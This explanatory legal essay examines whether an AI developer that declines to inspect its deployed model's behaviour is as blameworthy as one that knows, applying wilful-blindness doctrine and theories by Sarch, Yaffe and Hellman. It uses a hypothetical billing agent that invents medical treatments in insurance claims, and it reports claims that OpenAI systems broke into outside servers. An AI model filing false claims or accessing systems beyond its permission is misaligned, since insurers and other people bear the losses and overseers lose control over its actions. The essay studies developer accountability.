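# Do an AI developer's reasons for not inspecting its model's behaviour reduce its blame?

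## What does it mean for an AI developer to refuse to look?

Wilful blindness is a criminal law doctrine that allows a jury to convict a person of a crime that requires knowledge if he suspected that an incriminating fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Courts and scholars also call it wilful ignorance, deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. The standard example is a drug courier who never opens the suitcase. American prosecutors have also used the doctrine in cases of medical insurance fraud, money laundering, tax evasion and pollution.

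Companies that develop AI models can end up in a similar position. A deployed model may act thousands of times a day without anyone watching each action, and the developer often decides how much of that activity to record and examine. If its staff begin to suspect that the model is doing something unlawful, the developer can choose not to check, whether for a respectable reason, such as its users' privacy, or for a much less respectable one. Legal theorists disagree about whether the reason should affect how much the developer is to blame, but that question first requires a clear account of what counts as a refusal.

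### Knowledge, recklessness and the gap between them

Many crimes involve an ordinary act, such as carrying a box across a border or sending a bill to an insurer. Under the knowledge requirement, the act is a crime only if the person knows a certain fact, such as that the box holds drugs or that the bill is false. In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, the law professor Kenneth Simons splits knowledge into two parts: the person believes the fact, and the fact is true.

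Recklessness is a lower grade of fault. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Simons compares two people who each carry a package containing drugs. One is almost certain that there are drugs inside, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Other things being equal, the first is more culpable because he went ahead despite a much greater risk of committing a crime.

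Under that ranking, a person who strongly suspects something but avoids the one step that would settle it is only reckless, because he never becomes certain. Recklessness is not enough for a crime that requires knowledge. The doctrine of wilful blindness therefore treats reckless people who avoided confirmation on purpose as if they knew.

The best-known American example is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), in which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to take the car north. According to a drug agent's testimony, Jewell thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed a void but looked no further.

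The trial judge told the jury that the prosecution did not have to prove actual awareness if it proved, beyond reasonable doubt, that Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The majority approved this instruction, reasoning that a stricter reading of "knowingly" would make deliberate ignorance a defence, and that drug traffickers would make full use of it. The majority also held that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable, a separate and much-contested claim.

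Four of the thirteen judges dissented, led by Anthony Kennedy, who later sat on the Supreme Court. Kennedy objected that the instruction didn't say how strong the suspicion must be. A child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide not to find out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its ...", unless he actually believes the opposite. This applies whether or not he avoided learning the truth.

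The drafters' comment limits the rule to existing facts and excludes the future results of a person's conduct. The drafters were not thinking of software, but the limit would matter to an AI developer. Whether a billed treatment took place is an existing fact when the bill goes out, but an injury that a chatbot's advice might cause next month is a future result.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (2011) joined the strength of the suspicion to the avoidance. This was a civil dispute over a patented fryer. The law firm Finnegan recounts that the defendant had copied a product bought overseas, which carried no patent markings, and had then obtained a legal opinion on infringement without telling the attorney about the copying. The Court set two requirements:

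1. The defendant must actually believe it highly probable that the fact is true.
2. The defendant must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

Recklessness and negligence both fall short of willful blindness. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Supreme Court had never before applied this criminal doctrine to a civil patent case, and that the Court's standard might now govern every federal crime involving knowledge.

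The doctrine applies to fraud and false statements as well as drug offences. The commentary on the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, discusses a 2019 prosecution for health care fraud. The instruction bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors, lists a conscious purpose to avoid the truth as one way to prove that a defendant knew a statement was false.

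### How a developer can inspect a deployed model

Inspection means any step by which a developer learns what its deployed model does. The main ones are:

- Keeping logs of what the model received, what it produced and which outside systems it used.
- Running automated classifiers, which are programs (often smaller AI models) that scan the logs and flag suspicious entries.
- Having staff read a sample of the logs, or compare a sample of the model's work with outside records.
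- Testing the live model with made-up tasks to which the developer already knows the right answer.
- Following up complaints from users and from people whom the model's actions affect.

A developer that keeps no logs or other record of its model's output has also mostly given up classifiers and reviewers, because both need output to examine. Live tests do not require stored records or any real user's data, but a model may behave differently on an artificial task.

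### The billing-agent case

In a hypothetical case, a developer operates an AI agent that files 200,000 medical insurance claims a month for doctors' practices. Complaints come in, and the developer's staff estimate a 70% chance that the agent is inventing treatments. If it is, 1% of the claims are false, at $400 each, or 2,000 false claims totalling $800,000 a month.

Checking one claim against the patient's chart costs $50. Staff propose to check a random sample of 300, for $15,000. If 1% of claims are false, the chance of finding at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Finding none would lower the staff's estimate from 70% to roughly 10%.

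A manager declines the proposal, and the agent goes on filing. The case has three versions, which differ only in the reason the manager's memo gives: to protect users' privacy, to save computing and staff costs, or to avoid legal notice. Legal notice here means information that would trigger a legal duty or could later prove what the company knew. The case assumes that the law attributes the agent's filings and the manager's state of mind to the company, though in a real case prosecutors would have to argue for this separately.

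Courts typically leave "high probability" undefined, so it is unclear whether 70% counts. Simons thinks the Code's drafters almost certainly meant more than 50%, and perhaps much more, since they set "high" above the "substantial" risk that makes a person reckless. On that reading, the manager probably qualifies. But the Supreme Court also wrote in *Global-Tech* that a wilfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known", and a defence lawyer could fairly argue that this does not describe someone who sees a 30% chance of innocence.

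The staff's figures imply that a claim picked at random has only a 0.7% chance of being false. Their 70% is the chance that the agent invents treatments, and therefore that each month's batch contains false claims. Wilful blindness fits the case only if the charge depends on that broader fact, as a charge of running a fraudulent billing scheme might.

### What does not count as a refusal

A developer refuses to look when it suspects a problem with its model's behaviour and decides not to take an available step to inspect it. This definition excludes developers who failed to find out because they suspected nothing, had no way to inspect, or never made a decision about inspecting.

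A developer that never suspected a problem has not refused to look, though it may have been negligent, since a reasonable company might have suspected one sooner. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a "responsibility gap" around AI agents, in which the law does not treat software as having a guilty mind and the developer could not predict what the software would do. That description fits a developer taken by surprise, but it fits the billing company poorly because its staff had already identified the likely misconduct and quantified it.

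A developer also hasn't refused to look if it was unable to. Simons holds that a person who could not have found out, or who reasonably feared for her safety if she tried, may be reckless but is not wilfully blind. He cites Heredia, a driver who claimed that she first suspected there were drugs in her car while on a highway, where it was not safe to stop. An AI developer is in a similar position if customers run its model on their own machines, because it may be unable to see what the model does there. But the inability can be partial, since a developer that cannot read customers' records may still be able to test its own copy of the model.

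The opposite case is a developer that looks, finds its agent making false claims and lets it carry on. A prosecutor does not need to argue wilful blindness, because this developer knows about the claims. Reasons for not looking are irrelevant because it did look.

A developer that looks a little is harder to judge. Jewell searched the obvious parts of the car but did not look into the void. Similarly, a company might run a classifier that checks whether claims are correctly formatted, find no errors, and never read the charts. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, in a 1994 definition that Simons quotes, ask whether the person passed up "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" for learning the truth. They were writing about individual defendants, but their test also applies well to companies. A formatting check would not reveal an invented treatment, but reviewing the 300-chart sample very probably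 would, and a few people could finish that in days.

### Is declining to check a "deliberate action"?

*Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions, but on one view a manager who turns down a proposal has not acted. According to Simons, the Supreme Court apparently requires affirmative steps, because it criticised the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to stay ignorant. Similarly, under a Minnesota statute on environmental crimes, evidence that a person took "affirmative steps" to shield himself from information can establish knowledge.

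The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has been more willing to count a purely mental act as avoidance. In *United States v. Carrillo* (2006), it accepted "psychological avoidance", which means cutting off one's normal curiosity by an effort of will, but admitted that this is hard to distinguish from simply not being curious. It was sceptical of the idea in *United States v. Macias* (2015), but allowed that failing to ask questions can amount to evasion where it is unnatural or violates a duty. Simons finds it troubling that merely not asking could be enough, but concedes that this is less worrying than it looks because the defendant must still have committed the underlying act, such as filing a false report.

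None of these judges was considering AI systems, but logging shows why their disagreement matters. Suppose one developer keeps logs, hears complaints about its billing agent and switches the logs off. That is an overt act, and its timing is hard to explain innocently. A second developer never built logs. If it designed the system before anyone suspected a problem, its early ignorance is not a refusal. Once complaints arrive, it could start logging, but if it doesn't, it has only omitted to act.

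The company that switches off its logging system and the one that never builds one may be equally suspicious of their models and remain equally ignorant, so it is not obvious that one deserves more blame. Much of the difference is in how easy it is to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. A company can easily fail to build a logging system because it is not curious, but nobody switches one off for that reason.

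Inside a company, however, declining to check is seldom a purely private decision. One employee proposes the check and another, with authority, refuses it. Simons lists "instructing another person not to inquire" and destroying documents as examples of affirmative steps. The manager in the billing-agent case therefore probably took a sufficient step even under the stricter reading of *Global-Tech*, because staff were ready to pull the charts and the manager stopped them. The argument would be weaker if the proposal had gone unanswered, and weaker still if nobody had made one.

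### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI's possible responsibility for what its model, ChatGPT, did. According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors had reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The legal theory is aiding and abetting, under which Florida law can treat a person who aids or counsels a crime as a principal in it.

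The subpoena covered OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others and on cooperating with the police, including reporting possible crimes. It also covered the date of every change to those policies, the company's public statements about the shooting, and organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT employees for three dates.

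OpenAI denied responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. OpenAI told WPTV (*Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*) that it identified the suspect's account after learning of the shooting and passed the information to law enforcement. In a separate civil suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the terms used above, OpenAI is closer to claiming that it never suspected, or was unable to find out, than to defending a decision not to look.

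In late September 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) described the criminal investigation as a probe into possible charges, and none appear to have followed by early December. Florida is also pursuing a civil suit, filed in June. *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) summarises the state's position as that OpenAI "should have known" the damage its chatbot would cause, which is the language of negligence. In September the state asked for an injunction in that suit, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into outside servers. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that this sometimes happened without the company's knowledge, which is different from the company suspecting a break-in and declining to check.

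The investigation is therefore not an established case of refusing to look. The attorney general's announcement and the list of subpoenaed material contain no allegation that anyone at OpenAI suspected ChatGPT of assisting a crime and chose not to confirm it. If Florida prosecutors found evidence that someone did, they could raise the doctrine, since Simons lists a 2012 Florida appeals decision among the state rulings that endorse it. Such evidence might appear, for example, in OpenAI's internal policies and the dates they were changed.

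## Is refusing to look as blameworthy as knowing, whatever the reason?

The majority in *Jewell* held that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable, and the Supreme Court gave the same rationale for the doctrine in *Global-Tech*. If that is always true, the developer deserves the same blame in all three versions of the billing-agent case, whatever reason the memo gives.

Many legal theorists think this claim is too sweeping. Two of them, Alexander Sarch and Gideon Yaffe, have tried to work out when and why refusing to look is as bad as knowing. They wrote about people such as drug couriers, arsonists and executives, so applying their views to an AI developer goes beyond what they said.

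### The unrestricted thesis

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, states the courts' claim precisely and calls it the unrestricted equal culpability thesis. Suppose two people commit the same act, which is a crime only for someone who knows a certain fact. One of them knows it. The other seriously suspects it and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to find out. According to the thesis, if the two are otherwise identical, the second person is at least as culpable as the first.

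A wilfully ignorant person has to be compared with someone who knew but was otherwise in the same position. Sarch considers a looser test, under which the wilfully ignorant person need only be as culpable as somebody who could be convicted of the crime. He rejects it because some knowing offenders are barely to blame, such as a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. A slightly careless accountant might be as culpable as she is, but that wouldn't justify convicting him of knowingly assisting fraud. The billing company should therefore be compared with a company that had the same agent, customers and income but read the charts, found invented treatments and kept filing.

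The best-known argument for the thesis is the *Jewell* majority's, that if ignorance always excused, criminals would take care to stay ignorant. Simons quotes a federal appeals court that warned in 2012 about letting "the most clever, inventive, and sophisticated wrongdoers" hide behind their ignorance. But he treats deterrence as a policy argument, separate from the argument about blame. Deterrence gives the law a reason to punish people who refuse to look, but it doesn't show that they are as blameworthy as people who know.

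Simons bases this on the idea of "recklessness plus", in which deliberately avoiding knowledge is a further fault on top of the reckless act. The law already treats recklessness as more serious in some other cases where there is a further fault. Someone who kills recklessly is usually guilty of manslaughter, but he can be guilty of murder if he showed extreme indifference to human life, even though he neither intended the death nor knew it would happen.

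According to Sarch, most federal appeals courts accept the unrestricted thesis in practice, because they approve jury instructions that mention only suspicion and deliberate avoidance. The Ninth Circuit did so explicitly in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Such instructions also simplify trials, since the jury does not have to decide why the defendant stayed ignorant.

### Why lower confidence is a problem

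The main objection starts from the point Simons illustrated with the two package carriers. He quotes a general form of it, the Comparative Confidence Principle, from Sarch's book. The principle holds that if two people commit the same criminal act and differ only in how confident they are of the incriminating fact, the more confident one is more culpable. Defenders of the doctrine can't easily reject it, because it explains why the law ranks knowledge above recklessness.

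Judged only by how confident he was, the billing company's manager, who had a 70% suspicion, is less culpable than a manager who had read the charts and was practically certain. Sarch thinks a person can be wilfully ignorant of something he considers only 30 or 40% likely, which would make the gap wider, although that level of suspicion would probably fall short of the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires.

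This doesn't refute the unrestricted thesis, because one of the two managers also avoided the truth. But the avoidance would have to be bad enough to make up the difference every time. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch 2017) gives the example of Patty, who helps her adult son with a crate that she suspects contains something illegal. She decides not to look inside because she wants to preserve their relationship, and she would have refused to help if she had been certain. Patty is reckless, but it is hard to believe she is as culpable as a mother who knew what was in the crate.

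Experiments on ordinary people's judgments support the same conclusion. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews studies in which participants blamed wilfully ignorant people more than those who were ignorant by accident, but less than those who acted with knowledge. Participants also assigned less blame when finding out would have been burdensome. People's intuitions can be mistaken, but these results suggest that equal culpability is less obvious than courts have often assumed.

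### Sarch's restricted thesis

Sarch concludes that wilful ignorance is only sometimes as culpable as knowledge. The person must have breached a duty to inform himself reasonably, and the breach must have been culpable enough to make up the difference in culpability between recklessness and knowledge.

Sarch reaches this conclusion by counting two wrongs, which Agule describes in *Review of Alexander Sarch’s Criminally Ignorant* as the risky act itself and the failure to investigate the risk beforehand. In the billing-agent case, the company turns down the 300-chart sample, then lets the agent keep filing despite a 70% chance of fraud. Sarch measures culpability by how little regard a person's conduct shows for legally protected interests. Someone who passes up two chances to avoid harming others generally shows less regard for them than someone who had only one.

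In *Knowledge by any other name*, Child (2021) limits the duty to someone who is planning the act, foresees the risk, and knows that he can investigate without undue harm. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, such as an undue burden in investigating. The act and the refusal to investigate must also threaten the same protected interests. Ignoring warnings about its office's fire exits would not make a company more culpable for false insurance claims. The billing company meets this last condition, because the filing and the refusal both put insurers' money at risk.

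Agule thinks refusing to look is most clearly as blameworthy as knowing when investigating would have been easy and there was no legally recognised reason against it. In other cases, the theory gives no formula for how culpable a breach must be. A jury would have to judge that, much as juries already judge whether a risk was unjustifiable.

Child worries that the duty would treat much ordinary recklessness as knowledge. He asks whether an arsonist who is unsure if a building is empty must check every room to avoid being treated as if he knew someone was inside. The word "reasonably" limits this problem, at least for the billing company. Checking every claim in a month would cost $10 million, but the staff proposed only the $15,000 sample.

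Agule raises a harder objection by imagining Jewell driving a much longer route to the border. Jewell has no way of finding the hidden drugs, but he considers several times how likely they are to be there and keeps going. He too passes up repeated chances to stop. By Sarch's reasoning, passing up enough chances might make him as culpable as a courier who knew about the drugs, even though he never refused to look. A developer that could not inspect its model, but worried about it every month and left it running, would be in the same position. Agule finds it plausible that continuing despite these doubts adds blame, but thinks that convicting the driver of a knowledge crime goes too far.

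Child also doubts that adding up blame can ever produce the right kind. Even if the totals are equal, a person who avoided a difficult decision has done something different from a person who made it knowing the facts. This objection counts more against calling the first person "knowing" than against punishing him severely.

### Yaffe's model

Yaffe (2018), in *The Point of Mens Rea*, concludes that refusing to look is as blameworthy as knowing, without relying on a duty to inquire. He thinks knowledge matters to blame because acting knowingly shows how much weight a person gives to other people's interests. He models this using expected utility, which values each option by multiplying its benefits and harms by their probabilities.

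In the model, *s* is how much a person cares about harm to others. It is 1 if he cares as much as he would about an equal harm to himself, and 0 if he doesn't care at all. We can't observe *s* directly, but a person's choices put an upper limit on it. Yaffe gives people the benefit of the doubt by assuming that they care as much as their conduct allows, so a lower limit means more blame.

To apply this to the billing-agent case, we need to know what the company gains. Suppose it charges $1 per claim, or $200,000 a month.

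A company that knows about the fraud gains $200,000 and knows that going ahead will cost insurers $800,000. It goes ahead only if 200,000 − 800,000*s* is greater than zero, where *s* is how much it values a dollar of the insurers' money relative to a dollar of its own, so *s* must be below 0.25. If a company is only 70% confident that there is fraud and can't check, the expected loss to insurers is $560,000. Its *s* could be as high as about 0.36, so it is less culpable, as the confidence principle implies.

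Now suppose the company can check, and that the check is free and always accurate. Suppose also that it would stop filing if it found fraud. Its options are:

- **Don't check, and file.** It gains $200,000 and causes an expected loss of $560,000.
- **Check first.** There is a 70% chance that it finds fraud, stops and earns nothing. There is a 30% chance that the agent is honest and it earns $200,000 harmlessly. The expected gain is $60,000, with no loss to insurers.

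The company prefers not to check only if 200,000 − 560,000*s* is greater than 60,000, which means *s* must be below 0.25, the same limit as for the company that knew. More generally, if the benefit is *B*, the harm is *H* and the suspected probability is *p*, the condition is *B* − *spH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which simplifies to *s* < *B*/*H*. Because *p* cancels out, the limit would be the same if the suspected probability were 40%.

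Checking would cost the company income only if the fraud were real. By declining to check, it protects the income it would earn from filing in that case, at the insurers' expense, just as a company that knows about the fraud does when it files.

A check can miss a real problem, which is called a false negative, and the 300-chart sample has about a 5% chance of doing so. Yaffe finds that refusing to look is still as culpable as knowing when the check can produce false negatives. When the sample misses the fraud, the company files the same false claims that it would have filed without checking, so those cases add the same amounts to both checking and not checking and cancel out.

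False positives do make a difference, because a reviewer might flag a genuine treatment that the doctor forgot to record, and the company would then switch off an honest agent. Wanting to avoid that loss does not show disregard for insurers. If the check wrongly flagged an honest agent 10% of the time, the limit on *s* would rise to 0.26. Cost has a similar effect, since a company might decline to check partly to save money.

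| What the company did | Upper limit on *s* |
|---|---|
| Filed, knowing of the fraud | 0.25 |
| Filed with a 70% suspicion and no way to check | 0.36 |
| Declined a free, perfect check | 0.25 |
| Declined a free check with 5% false negatives | 0.25 |
| Declined a free check with 10% false positives | 0.26 |
| Declined a perfect check costing $15,000 | 0.28 |

The last four rows assume that the company would have stopped if it had found fraud. That is odd for a company whose *s* is really below 0.25, because it would be willing to file even with full knowledge and so has no obvious reason to avoid a free check. The proof fits someone who expects that the truth would stop him but currently prefers not to be stopped. The obstacle might be his conscience or, in a company, a compliance officer who would switch the agent off whatever the manager wanted.

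A company that would have carried on whatever a check showed is a problem for the model. Declining a free check does not change what this company does, so we learn nothing more about *s* from it, and the limit stays at 0.36. Yet one reason Simons gives for treating wilful blindness like knowledge is that the person would probably have gone ahead anyway. In an experiment that Kirfel and colleagues describe, participants thought a chief executive who had chosen to stay ignorant was more likely to have launched a harmful product even with full information. The model therefore proves equal blame for people who would have stopped, but much of the ordinary suspicion of wilful ignorance is directed at people who would have gone ahead.

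### Sarch's reply to Yaffe

Sarch accepts the proof for a free and perfect check but points out that real inquiries cost something. That cost raises the limit on *s* above a knowing offender's, so equal culpability is no longer guaranteed. Yaffe considers a person who could spend $5 to investigate a 10% risk of causing a $1,000 loss. The $5 raises the limit by 5 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.05, which Yaffe thought too trivial to reduce anyone's culpability. Sarch answers that a small difference is still a difference, though he concedes that many such cases will be roughly as culpable as knowing ones.

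The difference is small for the billing company. The $15,000 raises the limit from 0.25 to about 0.28, or to only 0.252 if one check would settle the matter for a year's filing.

Sarch's objection about motives is more damaging. The limit depends on how much the offender stands to gain, so an arsonist who burns down an occupied building for $2,000 appears less culpable than one who does it for $1,000. Similarly, if the billing company charged $2 per claim, its limit would double to 0.50. Criminal law doesn't normally treat a larger payment as a partial excuse. Sarch tries leaving illegitimate gains out of the calculation, but then the arsonist's *s* falls below zero, as if he would pay for the chance to do harm. Counting only a small fraction of such gains avoids this, but the larger payment still reduces the blame.

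Yaffe and Sarch disagree less about the duty to inquire than it first appears. In a footnote, Yaffe says that Sarch is mistaken to think the duty essential. Sarch replies that he means only a weak duty, which exists whenever failing to inquire would count against a person to some degree. He also argues that Yaffe's model, like his own, adds up two wrongs. If the billing company had declined the check and then switched the agent off, it would be less culpable than a company that knowingly filed false claims, because equal culpability requires both the refusal and the filing.

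### How a statute can settle the matter

A legislature can avoid this dispute by defining its terms. The False Claims Act, a civil statute, makes people who knowingly submit false claims for federal money liable to the government for penalties and damages. Under section 3729 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31 Money and Finance*, a person acts "knowingly" if he has actual knowledge that information is false, or acts in "deliberate ignorance" or "reckless disregard" of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

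The Act would apply to the billing company only if some of the claims went to a federal programme such as Medicare. If they did, the government could rely on reckless disregard, without showing that the manager avoided the truth on purpose. Deliberate ignorance would also be easier to prove than under *Global-Tech*, because the Supreme Court has said it covers people who are aware of a "substantial risk" that their statements are false and intentionally avoid confirming it. A 70% chance of fraud seems to qualify, although the company could again point to the much lower chance that any one claim was false.

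The definition is weak evidence about blame. It treats recklessness as equivalent to knowledge, though hardly anyone thinks the two are equally culpable, and its purpose is to recover public money. It also applies only to that section of the Code, so a prosecutor who charged the company with a crime would still have to prove whatever knowledge that crime requires.

### What a court would have to ask

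Under the unrestricted thesis, a court must decide whether the manager suspected the fraud strongly enough and whether they deliberately avoided confirming it. The memo may help to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. Once the court has decided both questions, the manager's reason for avoiding confirmation is irrelevant.

Under Sarch's thesis, the court must also decide how bad it was to turn down the check. The reason for refusing matters again here, but not simply as a motive, since Sarch thinks motives generally should not affect guilt. The court would consider how easy the check was to carry out, how much harm it might have prevented, and whether any legally recognised consideration weighed against it. In his 2017 article, Sarch leaves open whether such a consideration must actually have influenced the person who stayed ignorant.

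Under Yaffe's model, the company's blame depends on how little it must have cared about insurers' losses to decline the check. A reason for declining reduces the blame if it is a drawback of checking that could have led a company that cared more about those losses to decline too.

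## When does the reason for not looking change the blame?

In Yaffe's model, the manager's reason matters only as evidence of how much the company cares. Other theorists hold motive-sensitive views, on which the reason itself can affect blame. Two developers could have the same suspicion, turn down the same check and file the same claims, yet one could be more to blame because of why it refused. These theorists disagree about which reasons are bad enough to make that difference.

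### Staying ignorant to keep a defence

The philosophers Douglas Husak and Craig Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, count only one kind of motive. They start from the purpose of the concept, which was to let courts convict people like Jewell. The best definition is therefore the one that captures Jewell's state of mind with the fewest difficulties. Theirs adds three conditions to a bare suspicion:

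- The person has good, objective grounds for the suspicion, which excludes paranoia.
- He could find out by reliable, quick and ordinary means, and he is aware of them.
- He consciously wants to stay ignorant so that he can escape blame or liability if he is caught.

Someone who doesn't look because he is lazy, stupid or incurious doesn't meet the last condition, so he is not wilfully ignorant, though he may well be reckless.

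Husak and Callender think a person can be wilfully ignorant without believing it highly probable that he is doing something illegal. They imagine a foreigner who offers two American tourists $100 each to take suitcases home, and assures them that one of the cases is empty without saying which. Each tourist then sees about a 50% chance that he is carrying something illegal. If there were three tourists and two empty cases, each would think his own suitcase was probably harmless. Husak and Callender think the tourists could still be wilfully ignorant, because they have good reason to be suspicious.

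By that standard, the 70% estimate in the billing-agent case is more than enough. The complaints provide good grounds for suspicion, and the chart sample meets the second condition. Whether the company was wilfully ignorant would therefore depend on the reason in the memo, if that was the real reason. Only the manager who wanted to avoid legal notice clearly meets the motive condition. Even then, Husak and Callender would punish the company less than one that knew.

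Simons quotes a stricter definition, which the law professor Robin Charlow proposed in 1992. The person must have very good information that the fact exists, almost believe it, and deliberately avoid learning whether it is true. His conscious purpose must be to avoid the criminal liability that knowledge would bring. A 70% estimate might not count as almost believing. A manager who feared only bad publicity would not meet Charlow's definition, because he would not be trying to avoid criminal liability. He would be trying to avoid blame, which is enough for Husak and Callender.

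Sarch thinks a test that counts only the wish to avoid liability misses some bad motives. A person may stay ignorant because he wants to keep enjoying the proceeds of a suspected crime, without thinking about prosecution at all. Suppose the manager turned down the sample because finding fraud would end an income of $200,000 a month. Husak and Callender would not call that wilful ignorance, but greed seems no better a reason for staying ignorant than fear of prosecution.

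### What would the person have done if he had known?

Another approach is to ask whether the ignorance made any difference. David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers try to preserve deniability. They rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police have, and they cut the client off if he seems too eager to talk.

Luban distinguishes the schemer, who keeps himself ignorant so that he can deny everything later, from the person who looks away out of weakness. He asks what each would have done had he known. The schemer would presumably have gone ahead, since deniability is of little use to someone who would have stopped. The weak person might have stopped if someone had made him face the facts. If so, he seems less to blame than a person who knew them and carried on.

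For the billing company, Luban's approach depends on whether the manager would have switched the agent off after seeing charts with invented treatments. A company that would have stopped has the better claim to leniency. Yet that is the only kind of company for which Yaffe's proof establishes equal blame.

Sarch objects that people should answer for the state of mind they acted with, not one they would have been willing to act with. He revises the story of Patty, the mother who drives her son's crate across town without looking inside. In the new version, she is so anxious to keep her son's trust that she would have driven the crate even if he had told her it contained drugs. But he didn't tell her, and her reason for not looking is the same as before. It seems wrong to treat her as a knowing trafficker because of what she would have done if he had told her.

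The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland accepts that this example is a problem for simply asking what someone would have done with full information. But he still thinks motives determine blame, so a wilfully ignorant person is as blameworthy as someone who acts knowingly when their motives are equally bad. In his view, a motive is bad to the extent that it involves disregard for other people's interests.

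Wieland points out that knowing wrongdoers vary too. One may want to do harm, another may not care, and a third may hate what he is doing but lack the strength to stop. Wilful ignorance therefore can't be compared with a single level of blame for knowing wrongdoing. Wieland judges the person's conduct as a whole, so he sees no need to add the wrong of not inquiring to the wrong of acting, as Sarch does.

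He measures how bad a motive is by asking whether the person would still have done wrong if doing the right thing had been easier. Patty would have had nothing to do with the crate if her relationship with her son had been secure, so her motive is not very bad. A tourist who carries a stranger's suitcase for $2,000 he doesn't need would probably still have carried it in many situations where refusing was easier.

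This test is difficult to apply to a developer. A manager who refuses a check to save money would presumably have agreed to it if it had been free, and one who refuses in order to avoid legal notice would presumably have agreed if nobody could ever use the results in court. Almost any refusal looks forgivable once we imagine away the obstacle that led to it. Wieland suggests comparing people by how many easier situations it would take for them to behave well, but he doesn't fully explain what makes a situation easier. Without that explanation, a court could not use his test to distinguish a refusal made on principle from one made to evade responsibility.

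### Was the decision to stay ignorant justified?

In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain blind is not itself justified. She calls this the justification approach, and thinks that the motive is the wrong thing to look for. She assumes that the drug courier is culpable, then tests rival theories on two people who she thinks are not: a criminal defence lawyer who suspects that her client is committing perjury, and a doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about her pain.

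Simons agrees that such a lawyer or doctor should not count as wilfully blind if they don't investigate because of a professional obligation. The usual defence of the lawyer is that clients need to be able to rely on their advocates, even when the clients' stories are doubtful. Similarly, a doctor who treated every doubtful patient as a suspect would deny medicine to some people who really are in pain.

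Hellman argues that Husak and Callender's account cannot separate these professionals from the courier. American ethics rules generally forbid a lawyer to present testimony she knows to be false. A lawyer who avoids asking may therefore want to be able to say later that she didn't know, which is the motive Husak and Callender describe. She also has good grounds for suspicion, and she could find out more just by asking. She seems to meet all three of their conditions, yet Hellman considers her justified.

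Husak and Callender could reply that a good lawyer stays ignorant to serve her client rather than to protect herself. That would clear some lawyers. But two lawyers might avoid the same question and give their clients the same defence, one out of loyalty and the other to protect herself. It would be strange if only the second were doing something criminal.

A court can therefore reach different conclusions about the same refusal under a motive test, which asks why the manager refused, and a justification test, which asks whether the refusal was warranted. Suppose the manager sincerely believes that reading patients' charts is an intrusion and declines the sample for that reason alone, even though the doctors' practices have offered copies with every identifying detail removed. Husak and Callender would not call this wilful ignorance, because the manager is not trying to keep a defence. On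 Hellman's account the refusal is probably culpable, because the worry about privacy, however sincere, did not justify turning down a check that would have exposed nobody.

Hellman's account has its own difficulty with decisions that are only slightly unjustified. Simons takes an example from Sarch in which a drug manufacturer declines to study whether its product harms a small number of patients, because the delay would deprive many patients of its benefits. If that decision is only slightly unjustified, the manufacturer's blindness is culpable, but it hardly seems as bad as selling the drug knowing that some patients will suffer severe harm. A court could deal with this by asking how unjustified the decision was, which would bring Hellman's account close to Sarch's restricted thesis.

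It is also unclear how to judge a manager who avoided looking only to preserve deniability, when there was also a good reason not to look. If all that matters is whether the decision was warranted, a reason the manager never considered could excuse it. A court that found this too generous could require both a good reason and proof that the manager acted on it.

### Heredia and the safety excuse

American courts have argued over a narrower version of this question: whether the jury must find that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007).

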